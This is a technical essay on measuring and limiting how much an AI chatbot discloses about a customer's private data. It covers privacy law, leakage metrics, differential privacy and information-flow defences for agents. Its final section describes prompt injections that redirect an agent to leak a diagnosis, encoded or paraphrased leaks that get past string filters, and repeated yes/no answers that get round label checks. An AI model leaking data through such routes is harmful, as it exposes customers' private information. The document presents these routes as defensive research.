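Declassification policies express an operator's decisions but don't help the operator make them. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the existing norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality or consent. Pell's doctor may share her diagnosis with a specialist in confidence, but the insurer would violate a norm by sending the same words to her employer.

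Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum turned much of this into logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). A positive norm says when a message is allowed, and a negative norm states a condition that it must meet. Their main rule has roughly this form:

> Whenever p sends r a message containing attribute t of person q, at least one positive norm permits the message, and the message meets the condition of every negative norm.

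Barth and colleagues used temporal logic, which adds terms such as "at some time in the past" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A norm can then require that Pell consent before a message goes out, or that the insurer notify her afterwards. The researchers used it to express parts of three American privacy laws, including HIPAA, which covers medical information. In one example, patients may see their own health information, but the provider can hand over psychotherapy notes only if a psychiatrist has already approved.

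The model can account for some of what a recipient infers, because it can include rules for deriving some attributes from others, such as a postcode from a full address. The insurer could add a rule that metformin and a yearly retinal scan together imply diabetes, and a norm about diagnoses would then apply to a list of those claims. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance. The rules also can't express degrees of certainty, and metformin is strong evidence of diabetes but not proof.

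Other inferences don't fit the formula. It lists the attributes a message contains, and the word "blue" contains none, whether it comes from chatbot A or B. If the chatbot sends a form only to customers with diabetes, someone who notices that Pell got no form learns something even though no message was sent, so a rule about messages can't apply.

In the logic Barth and colleagues chose, each formula describes a single history of messages, so it can't express noninterference. This restriction also lets software check many of these formulas as messages go out.

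These limits apply more to the formal version than to Nissenbaum's theory, which could treat an inferred diagnosis as a flow of information like any other. Unlike noninterference, contextual integrity also gives a reason why Pell's doctor may learn what a stranger may not. An operator could use its norms to decide who may learn which facts, then use a definition based on knowledge to test whether anyone else learns them.

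### HIPAA's list and its alternative

Legislators have also had to define private data. Under HIPAA's privacy rule, American health insurers, doctors and hospitals can show in two ways that health information no longer identifies anyone.

The "safe harbor" method requires an organisation to remove 18 types of identifier about a patient or their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, account numbers, full-face photographs, and all parts of a date except the year. They also include most places smaller than a state, though the organisation can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

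Much of this list resembles the settings of a string-level filter, but the list also accounts for combinations. If 20,000 people are spread evenly over 80 birth years and two sexes, about 125 share any one year and sex. Sweeney found that a full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code would single out most people.

The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Official guidance gives the example of a patient whose occupation is recorded as the current president of a particular university. No pattern could find all such descriptions, because recognising them requires knowing which jobs are held by only one person. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

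That condition matters in a conversation. If a stranger asks whether Joan Pell has diabetes and the chatbot answers "Yes, since 2019", the reply contains none of the 18 identifiers, because the stranger supplied the name and years are allowed. An automated check for only those identifiers would pass the reply, but the insurer can't call it de-identified, because the insurer knows whom it is about.

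HIPAA's other method is **expert determination**, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge has to conclude, and document, that the risk of identification is very small. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. This is much closer to a definition based on what a recipient could learn, but it protects only the patient's identity and doesn't limit what someone learns about a patient they have already identified.

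The expert's conclusion also depends on the tools recipients have. Lermen and colleagues showed that an agent can identify who wrote some anonymised texts for a few dollars, so an assessment that assumed a human reader with a search engine could be out of date.

### The GDPR and *EDPS v SRB*

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and gives no exhaustive list for organisations to check against. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, directly or indirectly, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

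The definition covers paraphrases, encodings and pictures as well as names, because it doesn't specify the form of the data. EU law also covers some information that has to be inferred. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the EU's Court of Justice held that the special rules for sensitive data apply to information that reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly. By the same reasoning, a record that an agent opened a grocer's page for diabetics on Pell's behalf could count as health data.

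The insurer can use this definition to determine when the law applies, but it is too broad for deciding which replies to block. The chatbot handles personal data whenever it discusses Pell's claim with her, which is lawful. Other parts of the GDPR govern who may receive the data and why.

The definition also leaves open whose abilities count. This was at issue in *EDPS v SRB*, which the court decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which generally means with codes in place of names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with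 them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), sets out three findings:

- **Opinions relate to their authors.** A personal opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that the EDPS didn't need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to establish the link.
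- **Identifiability can depend on the recipient.** Pseudonymised data isn't personal data in every case and for everyone. If the codes really do prevent another organisation from identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that organisation.
- **The duty to inform depends on the collector.** The SRB knew who had written the comments when it collected them, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

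The judgment interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) calls the court's position "relative", meaning that the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

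That is similar to asking what each recipient could learn, but the third finding limits how far the insurer could rely on it. If the insurer sent coded complaints from Pell and other customers to an outside analyst, it would still have to tell those customers about this, even if the analyst could never identify them.

The legal tests differ both in what someone has to check and in whose knowledge matters:

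| Test | What to check | Whose knowledge or abilities count |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA safe harbor | Whether the 18 types of identifier are gone | The organisation's own actual knowledge |
| HIPAA expert determination | Whether the risk of identification is very small | An anticipated recipient's |
| GDPR | Whether means reasonably likely to be used could identify the person | The collector's or the recipient's, depending on the duty |

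### The proposed change to the GDPR's definition

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the definition of personal data. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a package meant to cut business costs. According to the text quoted by the National Law Review, if one entity could identify the person that information is about, the information would be "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity". It would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person.

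Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether this would change the law. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that none of the wording is new and that it reflects the court's earlier decisions. The EU's data protection authorities read those decisions differently. In a February 2026 joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators to reject the change, which the EDPS said would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The judgment partly supports both sides, since the court accepted that identifiability can depend on the recipient but refused to apply the recipient's point of view to every duty.

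National governments sided with the authorities. An April 2026 note on a draft compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the existing definition. It proposed a separate article on how to judge whether someone is identifiable, and a request for an opinion from the EDPB, the board of data protection authorities, on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October and that it also keeps the definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify pseudonymisation and when someone counts as identifiable.

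The European Parliament also has to agree, and its members are divided. Tar (2026), in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, reported in June that a draft from the civil liberties committee would delete several of the Commission's proposals to relax the GDPR. But members later proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. According to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking*, some of the European People's Party's amendments would limit the scope of privacy protection. noyb opposes the package, so its scores for individual politicians are partisan, but the amendments show that a narrower definition could still return.

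Negotiations between the Parliament and the governments can't begin until the Parliament settles its position. On 17 November 2026, the *Digitaler Omnibus* topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. The existing definition remains in force, so the insurer has to apply it as the court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

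## Measuring how much is disclosed

A phone system that checks Joan Pell's PIN, 4071, violates noninterference, and so does a faulty one that reads the PIN aloud. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, compare a similar pair of programs to show why a pass/fail definition isn't enough when an operator has to allow some leakage. The insurer needs a number that distinguishes the two systems, preferably one that measures what a stranger could do with the leak.

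*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) cites a survey that classified more than 80 ways to measure disclosure. Even the most widely used can give very different figures for the same reply.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a reply reduces a recipient's uncertainty. The uncertainty about a secret X before any reply is its entropy:

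> H(X) = the sum, over all values x, of Pr(x) × log2(1 / Pr(x)).

For a random four-digit PIN this comes to 13.3 bits. Let H(X|Y) be the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the recipient sees the reply Y. Then

> mutual information = H(X) − H(X|Y).

*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) interprets this as the average number of yes/no questions that an attacker no longer has to ask. The same measure is the quantity I in Kaneko and Baldwin's formula for the length of an attack.

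Here is the result for three replies about a random PIN:

- **An encoded copy**, such as NDA3MQ==, leaves no uncertainty, so it leaks 13.3 bits.
- **Whether the PIN is odd** leaves 5,000 candidates, or 12.3 bits of uncertainty, so it leaks 1 bit.
- **Whether 4070 is right** leaks about 0.0015 bits. The answer "correct" would remove all 13.3 bits, but it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. The answer "incorrect" removes one candidate, which is worth about 0.00014 bits.

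### Min-entropy leakage

A thief with Pell's bank card would care less about average uncertainty than about the chance of typing the right PIN. Min-entropy leakage measures how much a reply raises the chance of guessing a secret in one try. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, credit it to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. The best chance before the reply is the probability of the likeliest value. The best chance afterwards is

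> the sum, over all replies y, of the largest Pr(x) × Pr(y | x) for any x,

and the leakage is

> log2(best chance after / best chance before).

Suppose a caller learns whether a four-digit PIN is 4070. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the PIN is 4070, in which case the caller's next guess is certain to be right. The chance that the PIN is another value and the caller picks it from the remaining 9,999 is also 1 in 10,000. The reply therefore doubles the chance that the next guess is right, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so it leaks 1 bit.

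| Reply | Mutual information | Chance of guessing in one try | Min-entropy leakage | Average guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1 in 10,000 | 0 bits | 5,000.5 |
| An encoded copy | 13.3 bits | Certain | 13.3 bits | 1 |
| Whether the PIN is odd | 1 bit | 2 in 10,000 | 1 bit | 2,500.5 |
| Whether 4070 is right | 0.0015 bits | 2 in 10,000 | 1 bit | 4,999.5 |

The last two replies have the same min-entropy leakage, but their mutual information differs by a factor of nearly 700. This is because checking 4070 gives only one extra guess, while learning that the PIN is odd makes every later guess twice as likely to be right. Either reply doubles the chance of success for someone with one try left. With three tries left, the extra guess raises the chance from 3 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, and learning that the PIN is odd raises it to 6 in 10,000.

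The gap grows with the number of possible secrets. In Yasuoka and Terauchi's example of a login check with only four possible passwords, the two measures give 0.81 bits and 1 bit.

Mutual information can also make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a faulty chatbot reveals the whole PIN of any customer whose PIN ends in 0, and nothing about anyone else's. Its mutual information is about 1.5 bits, less than half the 3.3 bits of a chatbot that reveals only the first digit of everyone's PIN. But a stranger would guess a random customer's PIN in one try about 10% of the time with the first chatbot and 0.1% with the second. Smith used a similar pair of programs to argue against mutual information as a measure of security. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is an average, which suits engineers who will use a communication channel many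 times, but an attacker may see only one output.

### Maximal leakage

Min-entropy leakage has the opposite weakness, because it can be close to zero even when a reply helps a stranger guess every value except the most likely one. Suppose one customer in ten uses 1234 and the rest have random PINs. A stranger's best first guess is 1234, with a 10% chance of being right. Learning whether the PIN is odd raises the average chance only to 10.009%, so the leakage is 0.0013 bits. But for a stranger who already knew that Pell would never use 1234, the same reply would double the chance of guessing correctly. The insurer can't calculate the right figure without knowing what each stranger already believes.

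Maximal leakage removes that dependence by taking the worst case. Its formula uses only the system's behaviour:

> L = log2(the sum, over all replies y, of the largest Pr(y | x) for any possible x).

For the odd/even answer, each of the two replies is certain for some PINs, so the sum is 2 and L is 1 bit. The check on 4070 also gives 1 bit, and an encoded copy gives log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits. For any system without randomness, the sum is the number of different replies that the secret can produce. Maximal leakage therefore never exceeds the counting limit of log2(N) bits for N possible replies.

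Randomness lowers the maximal leakage a little. The chatbot that gives the first digit 90% of the time, and a random digit otherwise, has a maximal leakage of log2(10 × 0.91), or 3.2 bits. Its mutual information for a random PIN is 2.6 bits, and mutual information is never higher than maximal leakage.

Braun and colleagues proved that this formula gives the largest possible min-entropy leakage for any beliefs about the secret. Issa and colleagues extended the result to anything else the recipient might want to guess, as long as the reply depends on it only through the secret. They proved that

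> chance of guessing right after the reply ≤ 2^L × chance before it.

The limit still holds if the recipient decides what to guess after seeing the reply, has several tries, or needs only to come close.

This matters for Pell's diagnosis. If one customer in ten has type 2 diabetes, a stranger who always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time. A reply that reveals whether the customer has it raises the stranger's accuracy to 100%, which is only 0.15 bits of min-entropy leakage. But suppose the insurer sends every diabetic customer to one clinic and divides the others equally among nine more. A stranger guessing which clinic a customer attends has a 10% chance of being right before learning the diagnosis and, on average, a 20% chance afterwards. This doubling is the largest increase that a maximal leakage of 1 bit allows.

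*Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Liao, Kosut and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of measures with mutual information at one end and maximal leakage at the other. Mutual information applies to an attacker who is refining a set of beliefs, and maximal leakage to one who is making a single best guess. An insurer that locks an account after three wrong PINs is mainly concerned with the second kind of attacker.

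### Differential privacy on the PIN

Maximal leakage still averages over replies. Issa and colleagues assume that a designer can tolerate a reply that reveals everything, provided it is rare enough. Differential privacy makes no such allowance in its basic form, because it limits every possible reply. Applied to the PIN, it requires that for any two PINs v and v′ and any reply y,

> Pr(y | v) ≤ e^ε × Pr(y | v′).

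Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a limit that the operator chooses. When ε is 0, the two probabilities must be equal, which is noninterference for a system that uses randomness.

None of the replies in the table meets this condition for any finite ε. For example, "Correct" has probability 1 if the PIN is 4070 and 0 otherwise, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. To meet the condition, the system has to randomise its answers. If it answered the odd/even question truthfully only 75% of the time, each answer would be at most three times as likely for one PIN as for another, so ε would be ln 3, or about 1.1. The chance of guessing the PIN in one try would then rise to 1.5 in 10,000, instead of the 2 in 10,000 that a always-truthful answer gives. A PIN check can't work this way, because it would have to accept some wrong PINs, so the insurer has to declassify that answer and limit the number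 of tries.

The condition also limits what a stranger can come to believe. By Bayes' theorem, seeing y multiplies the stranger's probability for v by Pr(y | v) / Pr(y), where Pr(y) is an average of the reply's probability over all PINs. None of those probabilities is below e^−ε × Pr(y | v), so the average isn't either. Therefore

> Pr(v | y) ≤ e^ε × Pr(v).

Each reply multiplies the probability of any guess by at most e^ε, so k replies multiply it by at most e^(kε), and the total limit is kε. This holds even if the stranger chooses each question after reading the last answer, as long as each reply meets the condition given the earlier replies.

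With ε at 1 for each reply, the limits for a random PIN are:

| Replies | Highest possible probability of the right PIN |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 9 | 81% |
| 10 | No protection |

These are worst cases, and a real stranger may learn far less. But to guarantee a chance below 1%, an insurer would have to keep the total for the whole conversation below about 4.6. Issa and colleagues show that this form of differential privacy also limits maximal leakage to ε nats, or about 1.44ε bits.

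### With and without Pell's data

Researchers first developed differential privacy for published statistics. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without that access. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that a useful database can't achieve this in general.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, use the radio presenter Terry Gross as an example to explain the problem. Suppose a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and somebody has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Gross's height, even if she isn't in the database.

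The proof turns this into a general method. For Pell's PIN it would go like this:

1. Somebody who knows all the insurer's data picks a number that the insurer is going to publish and that outsiders can't guess, such as the number of customers with diabetes. Say it is 3,559.
2. They release a hint: "Joan Pell's PIN is 512 more than the insurer's number of diabetic customers."
3. A stranger who has only the hint learns very little.
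4. The insurer publishes the number, and the stranger adds 512 to get 4071.

In the proof, the hint is the secret encrypted with a nearly random key derived from the published facts, so the hint is practically useless alone. Adding noise to the statistics doesn't prevent the disclosure, because Dwork and Naor also build a key that tolerates errors. The only way to prevent it is to publish nothing useful.

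Nobody is likely to release such a hint, and Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived". They conclude that a definition of privacy has to deal with outside information, since no publisher can know all of it. Ordinary outside information can have a similar effect, as when someone knows that metformin treats diabetes.

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's goal with a comparison. Let D and D′ be two collections of records that are identical except that one includes Pell's record and the other doesn't. For any set of results S,

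> Pr(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S | D′).

What the insurer publishes may still harm Pell, but almost the same thing would have happened if she had withheld her data. The total of 3,559 would have been 3,558 without her, and with a little noise added, nobody could tell which it was. The hint would still narrow her PIN to a few values, but her record would have contributed almost nothing to that.

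In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied whether a service can receive a processed version of someone's data that is useful for one task and reveals nothing else. Some leakage is unavoidable because the answer itself is revealing. If an outside service sorts Pell's letter under "diabetes care", it has learned her diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues proved that, when the data never completely determines the answer, a version that helps with the task must also let the service infer something beyond the answer. The theorem doesn't identify this extra information, which may be harmless. It doesn't apply when the data completely determines the answer, because the user can work out the answer and send only that.

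### What the guarantee covers

Two systems can both have ε = 1 and protect quite different things, because the number has no meaning until somebody specifies how D and D′ differ:

| What differs between the two cases | What the guarantee protects | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| The PIN in the model's context | The PIN | The rest of Pell's record |
| One letter in the training data | That letter | Facts repeated in Pell's other letters, and anything in the context |
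| All of Pell's letters in the training data | Everything in those letters | Anything in the context |

A model trained with differential privacy can therefore repeat Pell's PIN exactly if software puts her record in its context. This wouldn't break the guarantee, which covers only what the model learned in training.

A guarantee for single letters weakens when several letters repeat the same information. Dwork and Naor note that for a group of c records the factor becomes e^(cε). If ten of Pell's letters mention her PIN and ε is 1 for each letter, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is more than the number of possible PINs.

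The comparison can also be between a record and a blank. Going from one PIN to another then takes two steps, via the blank, so a reply can favour one PIN over another by at most 2ε.

### Estimating leakage from outside

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a system leaks. The best attack by Fairoze and colleagues recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from lists of random numbers and similar replies. That is 8,200 times the success rate of a blind guess, so those replies together had a min-entropy leakage of at least log2(8,200), or 13 bits. A failed attack shows much less, since a better attacker might succeed.

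An auditor could try to estimate the maximal leakage directly by running the system many times with different PINs. Issa and colleagues worked out how many samples this takes. Up to a constant factor, the minimum is

> (number of possible replies) / (θ × log of the number of possible replies),

where θ is the probability of the rarest secret. With random PINs and only 1,000 possible replies, this is about 1.4 million. A chatbot that writes free text has vastly more possible replies, so the calculation is hopeless unless the auditor first groups them into a few categories. Grouping can hide a leak but can't create one, so the result is again a minimum.

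Deciding which of two programs leaks more can be difficult. Two runs can expose a violation of noninterference, but Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that when all secrets are equally likely, no fixed number of runs is always enough to refute the claim that one program leaks no more than another. The comparison is easier if the claim must hold for every probability distribution over the secrets, because two runs of each program can then refute it.

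Results also depend on what the attacker knows at the start. An attack that picks the right name from five candidates 30% of the time succeeds 1.5 times as often as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The same attacker might do better or worse with 10,000 candidates, so a success rate measured in one case can't be applied to the other.

To guarantee an upper limit on disclosure, an operator has to control how the system produces its text; seeing the finished replies isn't enough. Software that can change token probabilities can limit how far a secret shifts them at each token, then add up those limits over the whole reply.

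### Private text from a sensitive document

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply differential privacy to private details in a model's context. Their system paraphrases a document in these steps:

1. A recogniser marks the private details and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
2. For each new token, the model calculates one set of probabilities from the document with all the private details removed, and another set for each group with only that group restored.
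3. The software mixes each private set with the public one, giving the private set as much weight as the privacy limit allows.
4. It averages the mixtures and picks a token at random from the result.

They tested it on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The attacker had the rest of the document and had to choose the missing details from five candidates. Perplexity measures how badly each method predicts the original text, so a lower figure means that it preserves more, and 1 would be perfect:

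| Method | Perplexity | Attack success (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the original | 1.03 | 63% |
| Remove the private details, then paraphrase | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier private method | 8.44 | 29% |

DP-Fusion was far better than the earlier method, but only slightly better than deleting the details. A judge model preferred its paraphrases to paraphrases of the redacted text 45% of the time at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Thareja and colleagues expect a bigger advantage for documents with more private details, where deletion removes more of the content.

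The formal guarantee is much weaker than the attack results suggest. The values of ε ranged from 16 to 66. Even at 16, the guarantee alone would allow a stranger to learn a four-digit PIN with certainty, because e^16 is nearly 9 million. Thareja and colleagues present ε as an upper limit on the leakage and the attacks as a lower limit. The true risk lies somewhere in the very wide range between them.

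Like most methods for text, DP-Fusion also uses a relaxed definition that adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality:

> Pr(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S | D′) + δ.

Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001. That is small for a choice between five names, but it is ten times the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, so an operator protecting a short secret has to check δ as well as ε.

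DP-Fusion's guarantee covers only the details that the recogniser marks as private. Presidio missed 3.9% of the private details in these documents. If a recogniser doesn't mark the bakery on Mill Lane, DP-Fusion will treat it as public text.

### Private text from many documents

Most research on private text generation has a different aim, which is to produce artificial documents that resemble a private collection. The insurer could give artificial customer letters to a software developer, for example. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, separates the methods by how much access to the model they need:

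- **Private fine-tuning** trains the model on the collection while limiting the effect of each document, so the operator must be able to train the model.
- **Private inference** limits the effect of each document while the model writes, and needs the model's token probabilities.
- **Private evolution** needs only the model's finished text. It repeatedly generates candidates and keeps those that best match the private collection, using a noisy comparison.

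Fine-tuning uses the privacy budget once, during training. Private inference generally uses some of it for every token, as *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *EPSVec* (2026) avoids this by calculating a private summary of how the collection differs from ordinary text. The model can use this summary to write any number of documents of any length without using more of the budget.

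InvisibleInk shows how private inference works in detail. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, have the model score every possible next token once without any private document and once for each of B private documents. The software takes the difference that each document makes, cuts it off at a maximum size C, averages the differences and adds the average to the public scores. One document can therefore shift a score by at most C/B. For a text of T tokens, the total privacy cost on the scale they use is

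> T × C² / (2 × B² × τ²),

where τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. Doubling the length doubles the cost, while doubling the number of documents cuts it to a quarter.

Tests of the method on hospital discharge notes measured quality with MAUVE, a score for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones. With ε at 10 and δ at one in a million, the method scored about 71% to 74% using 8 to 16 model calls per token. An earlier method needed 64 to 128 calls per token for a similar score. But the model scored 68.6% without any private notes, so the notes added only a few points. With ε at 1 and seven notes for each text, the score was 66.9%, lower than without the notes.

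Newer methods do better at strict privacy settings. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) used ε = 1 and δ = one in a million to generate 2,000 artificial texts from a collection of peer reviews published after the models were built. By one measure, the distance between the artificial and real reviews was 0.40, compared with 0.60 for private fine-tuning and 0.78 for private evolution. In one test, a model trained on the artificial texts did nearly as well as one trained on real data.

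Artificial text can resemble a collection without preserving its facts. *ContinuousBench* (2026) trained models on artificial text and then asked them questions about the original documents. The models learned much of the original knowledge from text made without privacy protection, but very little from text made by privately fine-tuned models, even with ε at 10 or 100. Scores for resemblance didn't show this loss. Some of it is unavoidable, because a method that hides the effect of any one document must also hide a fact that appears in only one.

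Differential privacy can also degrade the text a model generates. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five models on three collections at four privacy levels. Under the stronger levels, the generated texts were at least 77% shorter, at least 9% less grammatical and at least 10% less varied in their word pairs. Classifiers trained on these texts were also less accurate at tasks such as identifying a cause of death from an interview with relatives.

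These methods suit a developer who needs a thousand plausible letters, but not a chatbot answering Pell, because its reply must depend on her record and there are no other records to average it with. With a strict limit and only one document, InvisibleInk's output is close to what the model would write without the document, so Pell would get a fluent reply about insurance claims in general and nothing about her own.

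## Tracking private data and keeping it away from the model

A useful reply to Joan Pell has to depend on her record, so the insurer can't hide the record's influence on the text, but it can control who receives anything made from the record. Information-flow control does this by labelling data with who may receive it, carrying the labels along as an agent uses the data, and checking them before the agent sends anything.

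### How labels work

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read each piece of data. Suppose the insurer labels Pell's diagnosis "Pell, her doctor, the claims team" and her PIN "Pell". Anything an agent makes from several sources may go only to people who appear on every source's list:

> readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

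The symbol ∩ means "the members that the lists share". Before a tool call sends a message, ordinary software checks the recipients against the message's label and allows the call only if every recipient is on the list.

Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to write to Pell's doctor. The agent reads the diagnosis, but not the PIN, and drafts a letter. The letter inherits the diagnosis's label, which lists the doctor as a permitted recipient, so the software sends it. If a prompt injection later makes the agent write to Pell's employer, the software blocks the email because the employer isn't on that list.

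The next table compares this check with an exact-match filter for "type 2 diabetes". The agent has read the diagnosis in every case:

| Text of the email | Recipient | Exact-match filter | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pell has type 2 diabetes | Her doctor | Blocks | Sends |
| Ms Pell has type 2 diabetes | Her employer | Blocks | Blocks |
| dHlwZSAyIGRpYWJldGVz (the diagnosis in base64) | Her employer | Sends | Blocks |
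| Ms Pell's body no longer responds properly to insulin | Her employer | Sends | Blocks |
| Our office opens at nine | Her employer | Sends | Blocks |

The software works out the label from what the agent has read, not from the email's wording, so encoding or paraphrasing the diagnosis doesn't change it. This is why the label check is right about the first four emails and wrong about the fifth, which contains nothing private.

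Many designs add a second label for trust, which records whether an outsider could have written the data. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. To defend against prompt injection, the software refuses consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted data could have influenced them.

An operator can require outgoing messages to pass both rules, but the design in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a message out if it passes either one. An agent that has read nothing untrusted is then allowed to email Pell's diagnosis to her employer, because the policy assumes the user intended this. The policy stops outsiders from stealing data, but it doesn't prevent accidental oversharing.

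### Why labels spread through a language model

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which inputs affect which outputs. In a language model, anything in the context can affect unrelated output, as the experiments with random numbers showed. Software that can't rule this out has to give all later output the combined label of the whole context.

The agent soon runs out of people it can write to, a problem researchers call label creep. If it reads Pell's PIN as well as her diagnosis, everything it writes afterwards can go only to Pell, and the software blocks the letter to her doctor even if the letter never mentions the PIN. If it then reads another customer's PIN, it can't write to anyone, because nobody is allowed to see both PINs.

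Shim and colleagues tested an extreme version of FlowSeal, their defence for agents, that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient instead of consulting its checking model. The agent completed none of its harmless tasks, because none of the recipients had prior approval and the people whose data was at stake ignored requests for approval.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating different sources inside a model as an unsolved research problem. Several designs avoid the problem by keeping the labelled text out of the model that chooses the actions.

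### Two models and hidden variables

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the risky text but has no tools. For the letter to Pell's doctor, they would work like this:

1. The planner requests Pell's diagnosis. Software stores it in a variable, a named container, and tells the planner only the variable's name.
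2. The planner asks for a referral letter based on that variable. The quarantined model reads the diagnosis and writes the letter.
3. The software stores the letter in a second variable, with the same label as the diagnosis.
4. The planner asks to send the second variable to the doctor. The software checks the label, fills in the text and sends the email.

The planner never reads the diagnosis, so its context keeps a permissive label and the planner can still answer a stranger's question about opening hours. If someone has hidden instructions in Pell's file, the quarantined model might follow them and write a bad letter, but it can't set the recipient.

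CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, has the planner write its plan as a program. Each value in the program has tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may receive it. An interpreter runs the program and checks the tags before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts an address from an untrusted email. The address stays marked as untrusted, so a policy can stop the agent from sending messages to it.

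*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also proves a noninterference theorem for a formal programming language in which it models CaMeL. The theorem doesn't certify any particular product. An operator still has to trust the interpreter, the user's request and the rules for each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that CaMeL's security depends on somebody writing every rule correctly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that the rules are local in time, so they are poorly suited to requirements that cover a whole sequence of actions.

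Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat settings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injections and completed a comparable share of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, citing both CaMeL and FIDES, put the loss in task completion at up to 30% for defences of this type.

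FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading it would tighten the planner's label. The planner can open the variable and accept the tighter label, or it can send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. A policy may treat a yes-or-no answer as safe because it carries at most one bit.

That exception works better for a single question than for a long series. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, fourteen yes/no answers are still labeled "yes/no", although together they can reveal a four-digit PIN. An operator who allows such answers also needs to limit how many are given.

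FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means private data can't flow directly into something an unauthorised person can read. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools, or from timing and message sizes. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because full noninterference would effectively forbid any outgoing call after the agent had read anything private. They treat the user, the models and the tool descriptions as trusted, and the guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies.

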